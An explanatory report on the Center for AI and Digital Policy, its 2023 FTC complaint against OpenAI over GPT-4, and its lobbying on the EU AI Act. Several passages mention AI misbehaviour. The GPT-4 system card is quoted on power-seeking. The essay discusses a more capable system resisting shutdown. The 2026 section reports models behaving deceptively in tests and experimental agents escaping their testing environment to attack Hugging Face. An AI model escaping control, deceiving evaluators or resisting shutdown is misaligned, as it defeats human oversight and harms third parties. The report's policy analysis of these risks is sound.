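# Marc Rotenberg, Merve Hickok and the Center for AI and Digital Policy

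## Who Rotenberg and Hickok are, and what they argue

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a small non-profit in Washington, DC, that researches and campaigns on the governance of artificial intelligence. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2020 and leads it with Merve Hickok, who used to manage recruitment technology at a bank. Both hold that AI should be subject to human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law, and that voluntary ethics codes are not enough. They argue for this through complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), advocacy on European AI law, and the CAIDP Index, an annual rating of countries' AI policies.

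### Two careers

Rotenberg was a computer programmer and chess player before he was a lawyer. In *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023), a Carnegie Council podcast interview with him and Hickok, he recalled lecturing on AI when Jimmy Carter was president. After law school he served as counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy on the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Georgetown Law, and later co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. He led EPIC from 1994 to 2020, according to InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. He has taught privacy law at Georgetown since 1990, according to the American Law Institute. Georgetown Law credits him with more than 60 appearances before Congress and more than 100 amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders to a lawsuit submit to the court.

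EPIC could not punish companies itself, but it could file complaints asking the FTC to act on conduct it considered a breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Rotenberg told the Carnegie Council that he had had success with complaints about Google and Facebook. In 2019, before CAIDP existed, EPIC filed one about an AI system, HireVue's software for scoring job applicants from their recorded video interviews. CAIDP used the same method against OpenAI in 2023.

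Hickok used to work for a buyer of hiring technology of the kind HireVue sells. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) told a House subcommittee that she had been a senior leader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, responsible for recruitment technologies internationally. She left because she saw that such tools can open up jobs but can also reject people for reasons unrelated to the role or their abilities. She then found the same problem in lending, tenant screening, education and health services. She founded AIethicist.org, which became the base for her work on how AI affects individuals and their rights. She also lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan and has written a book on how governments buy AI systems, according to CAIDP's *Fall 2025 Research Group*.

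### From a project in Boston to a non-profit in Washington

CAIDP began as part of the Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank under the former Massachusetts governor. On 1 July 2020 the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) announced that Rotenberg would direct a new centre there to promote an alliance of democracies on digital governance and to assess what individual countries were doing about AI. The assessments became the CAIDP Index. Rotenberg was still speaking for the centre as part of the institute in March 2021, when he commented on China for an article that Boston Global Forum's *Michael Dukakis Institute on Politico about Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduced. The separate organisation dates from that year, and CAIDP says it received charitable tax status on 20 December 2021.

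Rotenberg's and Hickok's titles at CAIDP have changed, and some biographies still give the old ones. Hickok appeared at the House hearing of 8 March 2023 as chairwoman and research director. Rotenberg was then president, the title Georgetown Law still gives him. By 27 July 2023 the Carnegie Council was introducing Rotenberg as founder and executive director, and Hickok as president and research director. By autumn 2025 Hickok was policy director instead of research director. As of July 2026, CAIDP listed Hickok as president and policy director, and Rotenberg as executive director and a member of the board.

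CAIDP has a modest budget. Siviq, a site that republishes tax filings, shows revenue of $924,220 and expenses of $552,163 for 2024, with four employees. Hickok earned $79,000 and Rotenberg $76,500, each for a 40-hour week. Revenue, nearly all of it from contributions, was 29% higher than the year before. CAIDP ended 2024 with net assets of about $803,000, more than a year's spending. The largest grant that Granted's *Caidp* traces through foundations' own filings is $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation in 2024. CAIDP's published list of donors also includes Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. No AI developer is on the list, though two donors are anonymous.

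CAIDP rated the policies of 80 countries in 2024, too many for its four employees alone. Much of the labour comes from its policy clinic, a semester-long course in AI policy. Participants follow policy news, assess the laws and practices of particular countries, and draft statements that CAIDP sends to governments and international bodies. Those who finish and sign a statement of professional ethics receive a certificate, and an advanced course follows the first. Teaching fellows manage the clinic and team leaders coordinate the research. A separate policy group has teams for the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United Nations and other institutions. Hickok told the Carnegie Council in 2023 that people from more than 60 countries had graduated, many from places with no affordable teaching in the subject. The clinic cost about $140,000 in 2024, a quarter of CAIDP's spending, and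 the tax filing shows no income from fees.

### The OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines

Two documents recur in nearly everything the leaders write, and Rotenberg had a hand in drafting both.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. They are not binding. Five of them describe trustworthy AI:

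- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five further recommendations are for governments, and include funding research, building skills and cooperating internationally. The G20 group of large economies drew on the Principles for its own guidelines, and more than 50 countries have endorsed one text or the other. The Principles are valuable to CAIDP because of who signed them. The United States led the effort under the first Trump administration, so an American advocate can ask Washington to do what it has already promised. Rotenberg nonetheless told the Carnegie Council that the Principles were more limited than the problem required, because the OECD was reluctant to prohibit any uses of AI.

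The Universal Guidelines for AI were meant to cover that ground. The Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC had set up, published them in Brussels on 23 October 2018 as *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). More than 150 experts and 40 organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had endorsed them before the launch, according to EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018). The twelve provisions give individuals the right to know the basis of an AI decision about them and the right to have a person make the final determination. They place eight obligations on institutions, including fairness, data quality, cybersecurity and an evaluation of risks before deployment. They also prohibit secret profiling and the scoring of citizens by national governments with a single general-purpose number.

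The last of the eight obligations matters most for CAIDP's later arguments. Under it, an institution that has set up an AI system has "an affirmative obligation to terminate the system" once human control of it "is no longer possible". The Public Voice called this the ultimate statement of accountability in the explanatory memorandum, reasoning that systems must remain within human control.

The termination obligation is thin as a legal rule. The drafters gave no test for when control has been lost and named nobody to decide. An institution that has lost control of a system may also be unable to switch it off, so the obligation is useful only if the institution acts while it still can. The obligation makes more sense alongside the duty to assess a system before and during deployment. According to the memorandum, a project should not move forward if an assessment reveals substantial risks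 to public safety or cybersecurity.

### Present harms and loss of control

Hickok's House testimony of 8 March 2023 is the fullest short statement of CAIDP's case to American lawmakers. The Democratic minority called her as its witness. The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Aleksander Mądry of MIT and Scott Crowder of IBM. The question in the hearing's title was whether the country was ready for a technological revolution. Hickok answered that it was not, because it lacked the guardrails, the laws, the public education and the expertise in government.

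Most of her examples were of people whom automated systems had already harmed: disabled applicants disadvantaged in hiring, black patients for whom health algorithms made inaccurate predictions, women given lower credit limits than men with identical assets, and innocent people arrested after a facial recognition match. But she also warned that AI can amplify risk "to a catastrophic scale", so "waiting until harms emerge may be too late". She asked Congress to pass laws requiring algorithmic transparency and limiting bias, and called Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for a dedicated agency a good starting point. She also wanted the White House budget office to issue the long-delayed rules on federal agencies' own use of AI.

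Hickok took care to make the programme bipartisan. Donald Trump's executive order of December 2020 had required federal AI to be lawful, accurate, understandable and accountable, and the Biden White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. She argued that the principles were settled and only implementation was missing. According to CAIDP, Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, agreed in closing that the country was not ready.

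Rotenberg reaches the same combination through law. AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals people intend. In 2024, Rotenberg also applied the word to the rules for AI, writing that they must align with fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. He still considered human control an open and existential question, and credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with posing it. Russell sits on CAIDP's board, as does Ursula Pachl, a European consumer advocate.

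*The False Choice Holding Up Congressional Action on AI*, published in The Hill in December 2023, makes the most direct argument for treating the two concerns together. Rotenberg wrote it with Okezue Bell, a Stanford student who ran Fidutam, a civil society group. Bell and Rotenberg objected to sorting experts into an "AI ethics" camp, which studies discrimination and opacity, and an "AI risk" camp, which studies catastrophe. They proposed that Congress draw on both camps and on the citizens whom AI affects. Adopting standards now that prevent discrimination, permit audits and ensure transparency, they argued, would also help keep AI from becoming a "civilization-destroying liability".

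Rotenberg and Hickok do not openly disagree, and much of their work carries both names. Even Hickok's line about catastrophic scale cites a letter to The New York Times that they had written together two days before. But they emphasize slightly different risks. When the Carnegie Council's interviewer raised generative AI, Rotenberg pointed to the termination obligation, in which anyone worried about existential risk could find a duty to take a system down. He also traced the worry back some 40 years to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had warned about automated decisions in weapons. Hickok said that companies were concealing where their training data came from, using customers' prompts for further training by default, and leaving the businesses that built on their models to carry the risks. She did not list loss of human control. Rotenberg also called for action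 on algorithmic bias in the same interview, and in March 2023 he had signed the open letter that sought a six-month pause in training the largest models.

### Red lines, state laws and training data

A red line in AI policy is a use or behaviour that the law forbids outright rather than permits under conditions. Rotenberg has used the idea since at least 2018. The two prohibitions of that year are red lines, though they don't use the term, and CAIDP's *Commentaries* quote him in 2019 urging the United States and other democracies to establish red lines for certain applications. In 2022 CAIDP began a campaign to ban facial surveillance. In September 2024 Rotenberg and Christabel Randolph, CAIDP's associate director, published the article *The AI Red Line Challenge*, and CAIDP's calendar for October 2025 includes an event on red lines at the University of California, Berkeley. Unlike these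 bans, the termination obligation forbids no particular use, only the continued operation of a system that has escaped control.

In 2025 Rotenberg and Hickok had to defend existing state AI laws. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had added a provision to a budget bill that would bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. On 13 May 2025 CAIDP wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief legal officers, and urged it to oppose the provision. A week later Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025) argued in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived* that Congress had failed to pass meaningful legislation, while the states had acted to protect creators and children and to make AI systems more reliable.

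The attorneys general did oppose it, in a joint letter to Congress that the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025) announced on 16 May, three days after CAIDP's letter. That is too short a gap to credit CAIDP with much influence, and the attorneys general had their own enforcement powers to protect. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. The effort resumed in November, when Trump asked Congress to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported.

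California has gone further than any other state in regulating AI, and CAIDP now has a branch there. From 2026, the state's AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information about the data they use to train AI models. CAIDP filed an amicus brief supporting the law on 21 July 2026, together with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a group of AI experts. Its position follows closely from the earlier texts. The Universal Guidelines oblige institutions to establish the provenance of their data, and Hickok complained in 2023 that nobody outside OpenAI knew what had gone into GPT-4. AB 2013 turns part of that demand into law, and the 2025 moratorium would have made state laws of this kind unenforceable.

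### Innovation and the gravest risks

Opponents of such rules have a respectable historical argument. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credits the success of the American internet to Congress's restraint in the 1990s, when it did not try to solve every hypothetical problem before companies could build anything, and the 50 states did not each have a computer commission. The law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* that supporters of preemption, including leading technology companies, also argue that a patchwork of state rules would burden developers and that Washington needs room to write a single national framework.

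Hickok replied in 2023 that people will not adopt technology they do not trust, so safeguards serve innovation. She could quote Trump's 2020 order to the same effect. Her evidence was weaker than her claim. She told Congress that Americans were "more concerned than excited" about AI, but her own footnote quotes the Pew Research Center's finding that 45% were equally concerned and excited. A survey of worry also cannot show that regulation raises adoption. The better reply is that people already suffer the harms in her examples, such as a wrongful arrest or a biased refusal of credit, and light regulation leaves them to bear those harms.

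The two sides are closer on the patchwork of state AI laws than they sound, because Hickok also asked for federal legislation. They disagree about what should apply until it passes. A ten-year bar on enforcing state laws, with no federal standard in their place, would have left few rules in force in the meantime.

People who fear loss of control most can make the opposite objection, that transparency and bias rules don't address the largest danger. Bell and Rotenberg answer that the same standards serve both purposes, which is true of some measures but not all. An evaluation before deployment can test for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and an outside auditor needs access in either case. But auditing a hiring tool for bias doesn't show whether a more capable system would resist shutdown, and disclosing training data would not stop one that did. CAIDP's termination obligation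 is meant for that case, but it still needs a test for lost control and an authority that can enforce it.

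## The 2023 complaint asking the FTC to halt GPT-4

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model, CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate the company and halt further commercial deployment of GPT. The complaint is CAIDP's best-known action in the United States. An FTC investigation of OpenAI became public that July, but it is unclear whether CAIDP caused it.

### How a complaint to the FTC works

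Anyone can send the FTC a complaint about a company. A complaint is not a lawsuit, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it or even reply. FTC staff can open an investigation, normally in private, and send the company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents and written answers. The FTC can then bring a case, in court or through its own administrative process, if it has "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law. Many investigations end before that point, according to *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

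The law in question is Section 5, which has a separate test for each half of the phrase "unfair or deceptive":

- A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. A company also deceives if it makes claims for a product without a reasonable basis for them.
- A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

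Neither test depends on whether a product is generally risky or whether the company knew about the risks, but CAIDP had the most evidence about what the company knew.

### Eight kinds of harm

CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), is 46 pages long and has eight headings: bias, children's safety, consumer protection, cybersecurity, deception, privacy, transparency and public safety. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's system card, a document published with GPT-4 that described the model's known dangers and the company's attempts to reduce them. CAIDP quoted it at length and concluded that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks".

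Citing OpenAI's own statements worked well where the company had been frank. OpenAI had found that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning associations for marginalized groups. It had written that the model might lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack, and that people could use it with outside data to try to identify private individuals. On public safety, CAIDP quoted a passage on "emergent" behaviour, in which OpenAI listed making long-term plans and accumulating power among the abilities that worried it. OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

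On transparency, CAIDP objected that OpenAI had declined to disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, training data or training methods. CAIDP quoted several researchers who said that outsiders could not test for harms without this information.

The evidence was thinner elsewhere in the complaint. The section on children relied on a senator's letter about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and on the absence of any child safety measures from the system card. The consumer protection section consisted mostly of questions that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had posted on Twitter two days earlier, such as what would stop a chatbot from giving bad advice on debt. CAIDP wrote that GPT-4 allowed criminals to develop malware, but it cited January 2023 research that had tested ChatGPT. GPT-4 had not yet been released, and ChatGPT ran on an earlier model, as O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint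 Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) points out. The privacy section described a real incident, a fault that month that had shown some users other people's chat histories, but it also spent two pages on European data protection law, which the FTC does not enforce.

### What CAIDP asked for

CAIDP wanted the FTC to investigate, to find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, and then to:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI
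- require an independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment
- require compliance with the FTC's guidance on AI before further deployment
- require independent assessment throughout the life of the system
- set up a public mechanism for reporting incidents involving GPT-4, like the one for consumer fraud
- begin a rulemaking on baseline standards for generative AI products

It is unclear whether the first request, to halt "further commercial deployment," meant withdrawing GPT-4 from sale or only blocking new versions, and CAIDP used language elsewhere that fits either reading. Granting the third request would have made the FTC's AI guidance, which was only non-binding advice to businesses, legally binding on OpenAI.

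Strong remedies had some precedent. In 2021 the FTC made a photo app's developer delete the models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2022 it made another company destroy algorithms derived from children's data. *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), CAIDP's web page tracking the case, lists both. But those were settlements over particular misuses of data. Halting a general-purpose product because it had not been independently assessed would have gone much further.

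Before filing the complaint, Rotenberg and Hickok published a letter on 20 March announcing that they would ask the FTC for a moratorium on further commercial versions of GPT. They argued that generative AI was approaching a tipping point and that people needed to "assert agency over the technologies we create before we lose control". They also wanted a national commission on AI's effects.

The better-known pause letter became news on 29 March, the day before CAIDP filed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had organised it, and Rotenberg was among the signatories. CAIDP described the suspension sought in the letter as "precisely the focus of this Complaint", which was not quite right. The letter asked every AI lab to stop *training* systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but left GPT-4 itself on the market. CAIDP was asking the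 FTC to stop OpenAI from *deploying* its products, with no fixed end date. Such an order would have had legal force, unlike the letter, but it would not have covered other labs or a dangerous model that OpenAI trained but did not release.

Loss of control was prominent in the letter of 20 March but fits awkwardly in the complaint. CAIDP conceded that existential risk "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority", then gave three paragraphs to Stuart Russell's warnings about it. It also quoted the termination obligation from the Universal Guidelines for AI, but none of the remedies would have required OpenAI to shut down a system it could no longer control.

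### Are fabricated answers deceptive?

Language models sometimes state false things fluently and confidently, which engineers call hallucination. CAIDP argued that for the FTC's purposes such outputs "should best be understood as 'deception'", and this allegation is a good test of the whole complaint.

CAIDP took the word from a 2021 DeepMind paper, which uses it for cases where a model's prediction gives a user a false belief. Under Section 5, a false belief is not enough, and something OpenAI said, left out or did must have been likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. OpenAI had said publicly on its blog that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", so someone who had read that would expect mistakes. OpenAI's admissions show that it knew about the problem, but they are also its best defence against the charge that it misled anyone.

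However, few consumers read system cards, and OpenAI's own findings suggest that a general warning becomes less effective over time. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's errors could be more convincing than those of earlier models, and that people come to trust a model that is usually right. CAIDP used both findings. It also quoted FTC guidance that merely warning customers about misuse is hardly enough, but that guidance was about deterring bad actors, not about ordinary users believing a wrong answer.

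CAIDP might have done better with a narrower claim. Companies get into trouble under Section 5 for advertising claims they cannot support, and the complaint includes one possible example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, had suggested that GPT-4's exam results might be unreliable because OpenAI may have tested the model on questions in its training data. If OpenAI was promoting GPT-4 with scores it could not support, that is close to ordinary false advertising. CAIDP discussed this in one paragraph. Its legal analysis sets out the test for deception but never applies it, element by element, to a particular statement by OpenAI.

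The complaint seems to fit unfairness better than deception, since a warning is no defence if people cannot avoid the injury. A user cannot prevent their chat history from appearing on a stranger's screen, and a person about whom a chatbot invents a crime may never have used the product. ArentFox Schiff thought the FTC's later questions about false statements were probably aimed at unfairness, but observed that it is easy to think of hallucinations that would not violate Section 5. CAIDP would still have had to show substantial injury and weigh it against GPT-4's benefits. Most of the harms it alleged were predictions, and it did not try to weigh them against the benefits.

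CAIDP relied instead on policy, declaring that the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines were both "established public policies" within the meaning of the FTC Act and that the FTC "is expected to consider" such policies. The statute, which CAIDP quoted correctly in a footnote, only permits the FTC to consider them alongside all other evidence, and they "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. The US government has endorsed the OECD AI Principles, but the Universal Guidelines are a civil society statement that Rotenberg helped to draft, and support from several hundred experts and organisations doesn't make them public policy. Even if the FTC had accepted both as established policies, it would still have needed to find injury to consumers.

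### The supplements and the FTC's investigation

CAIDP heard nothing from the FTC for months. The FTC confirmed to CIO Dive, a trade publication, that it had received the complaint, but would not comment further. On 18 May Christabel Randolph, then a CAIDP fellow, told the commissioners at an open meeting that CAIDP had not received even an acknowledgement, and asked whether they had opened an investigation.

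On 10 July CAIDP filed a supplement. By then regulators in Italy, Canada, France and several other countries were looking into OpenAI. Italy had stopped the company from processing Italians' data, then lifted the ban once OpenAI gave users more control over the data it kept. CAIDP contrasted these actions with the FTC's silence, and added risks to democracy to its list of harms.

Three days later The Washington Post published a leaked civil investigative demand from the FTC to OpenAI. CAIDP announced the news with the words "Following CAIDP Complaint" and argued that the FTC's questions closely tracked CAIDP's filings.

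The demand had 49 questions and 17 requests for documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), another law firm's analysis. The overlap with the complaint is real, as a comparison with the accounts by Mintz, ArentFox Schiff and Frankfurt Kurnit, a third firm, makes plain:

| CAIDP's heading | What the FTC asked about |
|---|---|
| Bias | Complaints about the "safety challenges" in the system card, which include bias |
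| Children's safety | No specific question in the firms' accounts |
| Consumer protection | No direct match for BEUC's worries about financial advice and credit scoring |
| Cybersecurity | Security incidents, attacks through malicious prompts, and the safety of plugins |
| Deception | Advertising claims about accuracy, disclosures of limitations, and research on what consumers understood |
| Privacy | Personal information in training data, users' requests to delete data, and the March 2023 leak |
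| Transparency | The sources of training data and how OpenAI selected them |
| Public safety | Safety assessments before launch, and complaints about dangers in the system card, including weapons |

But the FTC's questions could match CAIDP's because both drew on the same material. CAIDP built its complaint on the GPT-4 system card, which the FTC's demand also cites. The March leak was public knowledge. The FTC had been publishing warnings about AI products since before the complaint, and in May its chair, Lina Khan, had argued in The New York Times that AI should be regulated.

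The differences between CAIDP's complaint and the FTC's investigation also make it less likely that one simply led to the other. The FTC gave two subjects for its investigation, privacy and data security, and harm to consumers "including reputational harm". The second was largely about false or disparaging statements that ChatGPT made about real people, which is not among CAIDP's eight headings. The FTC had also dealt with both subjects before. Mintz points to its 2011 settlement with Facebook over privacy, and to a 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly for disclosing the email addresses of more than 600 Prozac users. The FTC seems to have kept to familiar theories, while CAIDP had offered it a much wider set.

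*FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (Logan, 2023) placed the investigation "on the heels of" CAIDP's supplement, but also after several class actions against the company. The supplement could hardly have prompted the investigation, because the FTC is unlikely to have drafted 49 multipart questions in three days. The original complaint could have, since it reached the agency more than three months earlier and gathered much of the relevant evidence in one place. A fair guess is that it added some pressure to an agency that was already interested, but only the FTC's files or officials could confirm this.

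Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the investigation in a letter to Khan dated 11 September 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). Khan had proposed in The New York Times that the FTC go after companies whose AI tools enable scammers, as well as the scammers themselves. Cruz argued that the FTC had traditionally pursued the harm done with a product, not the product's design, and compared Khan's approach to regulating how phones are built in order to enforce the do-not-call list. He also objected to the demand sent to OpenAI, arguing that Congress had not authorised the FTC to police bias or disinformation in AI outputs and that much of that material was constitutionally protected speech. This second objection is weak against questions about leaked payment data or false advertising. It is stronger against the sections of CAIDP's complaint on bias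 and public safety, and the complaint doesn't discuss free speech.

In August 2023 CAIDP filed a separate complaint about Zoom, the video-meeting company, which was then facing protests over terms of service that appeared to let it train AI on customers' data. In mid-November CAIDP sent the FTC a second supplement on OpenAI, a 37-page document describing foreign enforcement and new problems with ChatGPT. The covering letter to Khan quoted a new executive order on AI in which President Biden promised to enforce existing consumer protection law.

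There is no public sign of how the investigation ended. The FTC never ordered the halt that CAIDP wanted, and no case against OpenAI is known to have resulted from the 2023 demand. In March 2025 someone requested the agency's file under freedom of information law, but the request described an antitrust investigation. The correspondence in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (Wayne, 2025) contains acknowledgements but no findings.

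On 29 October 2024 Rotenberg's former organisation, EPIC, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI over the data and security practices around its GPTs and the interfaces through which other companies use its models. EPIC's complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), also relies on Section 5 and accuses OpenAI, much as CAIDP had, of failing to meet "established public policy standards" for responsible AI.

### The 2026 subpoenas and the state lawsuits

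The FTC is now investigating OpenAI again, along with its competitor Anthropic. It opened the new inquiry in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September. Two weeks later the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), and the FTC also planned to make executives testify. The background was a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

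The states have gone further and sued OpenAI. Eight attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (2026). This allegation fits consumer protection law better than CAIDP's argument about fabricated answers because it is based on what the company told the public. Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

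Florida's request is the closest to what CAIDP sought in 2023. The state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. That goes further than CAIDP's request, which concerned only deployment. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026, but voluntarily, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

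California's suit deals with at least an early form of what CAIDP had thought was beyond the FTC's reach. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats this as a breach of state law on unfair business practices and public nuisance. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later, so a duty to terminate such a system would have been of little use.

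There is no evidence that CAIDP's complaint led to any of this. Curi connects the subpoenas to the recent safety incidents and does not mention CAIDP. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest a different precedent for the eight state suits, an August settlement with Meta that may have made the attorneys general more eager to bring cases against large technology companies.

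## Advocacy on the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty

In the United States, CAIDP had to apply an old consumer law to GPT-4, but in Europe two institutions were writing new laws for AI. The European Union, a bloc of 27 countries, adopted the EU AI Act, which binds companies and public bodies that make, sell or use AI in the EU market, wherever they are based. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover for a practice that the Act bans, according to Biometric Update's *EU ban on high-risk AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved*. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, drew up the AI Treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it, including states outside Europe. The treaty sets no fines, and each state has to carry it out through its own laws.

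### Six demands on the EU AI Act

CAIDP began lobbying before the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had published a proposal. On 1 March 2021 it told the European Parliament that democratic values urgently needed protection in a global framework "with legal force". The Commission published its draft on 21 April, and CAIDP sent in its recommendations on 28 July. CAIDP collects these statements on a web page titled *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The page also has a longer list of recommendations for Sweden, which chaired the meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2023. CAIDP wanted changes before or during the final negotiations between the governments, Parliament and the Commission, which ended in a deal that December.

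Six of CAIDP's demands fared as follows:

| CAIDP's demand | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban emotion recognition and predictive policing | Bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions. Bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Diluted |
| Apply the bans to companies as well as public bodies | Bans social scoring by either, where the Commission's draft covered only public authorities. The ban on live facial recognition in public covers only police use, with exceptions | Partly adopted |
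| Require impact assessments in advance | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights | Diluted |
| Regulate general-purpose AI | Developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks | Adopted |
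| Remove the national security exclusion | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Refused |
| Oblige institutions to terminate systems no longer under human control | Human overseers of a high-risk system must be able to stop it, but the Act has no general duty to shut it down once control is lost | Refused |

Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act was closer to some of CAIDP's goals than the final deal was. It would have banned emotion recognition by police and border guards, but the final deal did not. The Act's impact assessments are also weak. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) objects that organisations using high-risk AI must list the risks to people but have no explicit obligation to prevent them. A public agency could record a risk of discrimination in its assessment and use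 the system anyway, although other EU law would still forbid the discrimination.

When CAIDP got what it wanted, others had usually asked for the same thing. In June 2021, five weeks before CAIDP's July statement, the EU's own privacy regulators called for bans on facial recognition in public spaces, most emotion recognition and all social scoring, as Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021) reported. In November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and 119 other organisations published a joint call for an Act centred on fundamental rights. A later coalition statement in Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) also called for impact assessments and bans on abusive surveillance. Amnesty's coalition says it "successfully convinced" the EU that the assessments were needed.

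CAIDP can fairly claim to have been early and consistent, and to have had some access. It met members of the European Parliament in Washington in 2021, 2022 and 2023. When two parliamentary committees added protections for children, group complaints and safeguards against misinformation, CAIDP noted that these were three of its five recommendations on risks to society. But none of this shows that the Act would have been different without CAIDP. The EU refused the termination obligation, which was probably CAIDP's most distinctive demand.

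Much of the detail on general-purpose models went into a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. CAIDP took part in the drafting through three working groups. It complained to the EU's AI Office that the third draft required developers to disclose only contact details and had made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. It called this "UNACCEPTABLE". Under the final code of July 2025, signatories with the most powerful models must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The four include loss of control, the danger behind CAIDP's termination obligation, but not discrimination or privacy.

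CAIDP Europe separately advised the AI Office on its guidelines for the banned practices. It wanted the office to state explicitly that the bans apply to private companies, and to treat "dark patterns" (website designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend) as manipulation or deception.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act fall on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" (Euronews, 2025). They wanted time for "reasonable implementation" and for further simplification of the rules.

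CAIDP's standing reply to such critics is that it "fundamentally disagree[s]" that rules for trustworthy AI are at odds with innovation. It wrote this in response to an earlier report that it thought would worsen the draft Act. The reply does not address the companies' practical complaint, which was partly that the technical standards they needed to comply were late. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) is more specific and says that industry dominated the writing of the standards and was mainly responsible for the delay. This is a good reason not to reward the large companies, but a small firm that had no part in writing the standards would still have had to comply without them.

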